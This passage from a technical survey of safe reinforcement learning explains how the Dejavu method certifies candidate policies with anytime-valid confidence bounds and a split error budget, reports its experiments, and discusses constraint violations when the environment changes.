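3. Compute an upper confidence bound on the candidate's cost that is valid at every sample size.
4. If the bound is within the limit, the candidate becomes the new baseline. Otherwise, collect more baseline episodes, up to a maximum, or reject the candidate.

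If a confidence bound holds simultaneously at all sample sizes, the operator can check the result after each batch and stop once it is sufficient. Repeated checks with an ordinary confidence bound would raise the chance of an error.

The same issue comes up across many deployments. Dejavu fixes a total error budget and releases it in fractions of 1/2, 1/6, 1/12 and so on, which add up to 1. When a candidate passes a test, the next test reuses that test's share. This is valid because either the new policy is unsafe and the guarantee has already failed, or it is safe and the share was not needed.

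The guarantee treats the initial baseline separately. The probability that any deployed policy is ever unsafe is at most

$$\alpha_{\pi_0}+\alpha,$$

where $\alpha_{\pi_0}$ bounds the probability that the initial policy was unsafe and $\alpha$ is the budget for all the tests. Tangri and Calliess use 0.025 and 0.075, a total of 10%. They check the initial policy on its own production episodes, so an operator who had doubts about it would still have to run it to find out.

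An unsafe baseline does less harm here than in the other methods. The weights use the baseline's action probabilities but not its cost, so the test of a candidate remains valid even if the baseline exceeds the limit. As in COPTIMIST, the transition probabilities cancel in the weights, and so do the probabilities of any variables missing from the state, provided both policies act on the same observed state. In the braking example, the test would detect the danger if the baseline sometimes drove fast and braked late in the same episode. If it never did so, its data could not be used to test a policy that does.

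Dejavu also caps the weights, which is the only step that can make the estimate too low. Tangri and Calliess measure this effect by the average weight after capping, which is 1 if the cap never applies. If this average falls to 0.98 at every step, the estimate can be too low by up to 2% of the largest possible cost. Penalising candidates for moving far from the baseline keeps the weights close to 1, but it also limits how much each update can improve the policy.

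A poor simulator affects only how long a test takes. Suppose an episode's cost can be at most 10, the limit is 5, the cap on the weights is 2 and the test may err with probability 0.02. By their formula, a candidate with a slack of 0.5 needs at least 235 baseline episodes on average, and one with a slack of 0.05 needs at least 2,350. Collecting more data can't certify an unsafe candidate, except through the test's small error probability.

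Tangri and Calliess tested Dejavu on a running robot with a speed limit, a robot that navigates around 16 hazard regions, and a small icy grid. Both the training and production systems were simulated, and the training simulators were deliberately too optimistic. Over 20 runs per task, Dejavu's guarantee held, and it earned more reward than the other safe methods. High Confidence Policy Improvement, which also tests candidate policies on stored data, stayed safe but barely improved on the initial policy. Constrained Policy Optimization learned directly in production and earned the most reward, but it often deployed policies that exceeded the limit. SPiDR was safe without production data, but it earned less than Dejavu and needed its penalty tuned for each production system.

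Twenty runs are too few to tell a 10% failure rate from a 5% one, so support for the guarantee comes from the proof. Dejavu also needs a lot of data, with a budget of 10 million production steps on each robot task and 1 million on the grid.

### When the environment changes

Dejavu, OptPess-LP, DOPE and S-OPS all assume that the production system never changes. If it does change, old data become misleading, and the baseline may go out of date too.

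Suppose an agent has learned that A costs 0.3 and B costs 0.6, and it plays B two thirds of the time. If A's cost then rises to 0.45, the expected cost immediately becomes 0.55. If the agent averages over all its data and had played A 10,000 times before the change, its estimate of A's cost is still only 0.375 after another 10,000 plays. Without allowances for error, it would then play B 56% of the time, at an expected cost of 0.53.

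The agent could use only the latest 1,000 plays of each action. With the formula of Liu and colleagues and $\delta=0.05$, its confidence widths then never shrink below about 0.13 in a run of 100,000 episodes. If it adds one width to each estimated cost, it can play B only about 22% of the time and earns 0.53 per episode instead of 0.8, however long it learns. This caution also keeps its expected cost at 0.48 when the change happens, which is within the limit. In this example, an agent that has to be ready for changes therefore can't achieve sublinear regret.

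Research on changing environments has so far relied more on such trade-offs than on zero-violation proofs. *Adjustment Speed as a Safety Constraint for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that violations can occur whenever the environment changes faster than the agent adapts, and proposes accounting for adaptation speed. *Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning under Nonstationarity via Adaptive Safety Constraints* (2026) compares three agents under strong changes. The agent without constraints earned a high reward but had by far the most violations. The agent with fixed constraints had fewer, and LILAC+ had the fewest. LILAC+ adjusts its constraints based on current and predicted conditions, how fast it can adapt, and its remaining safety budget.
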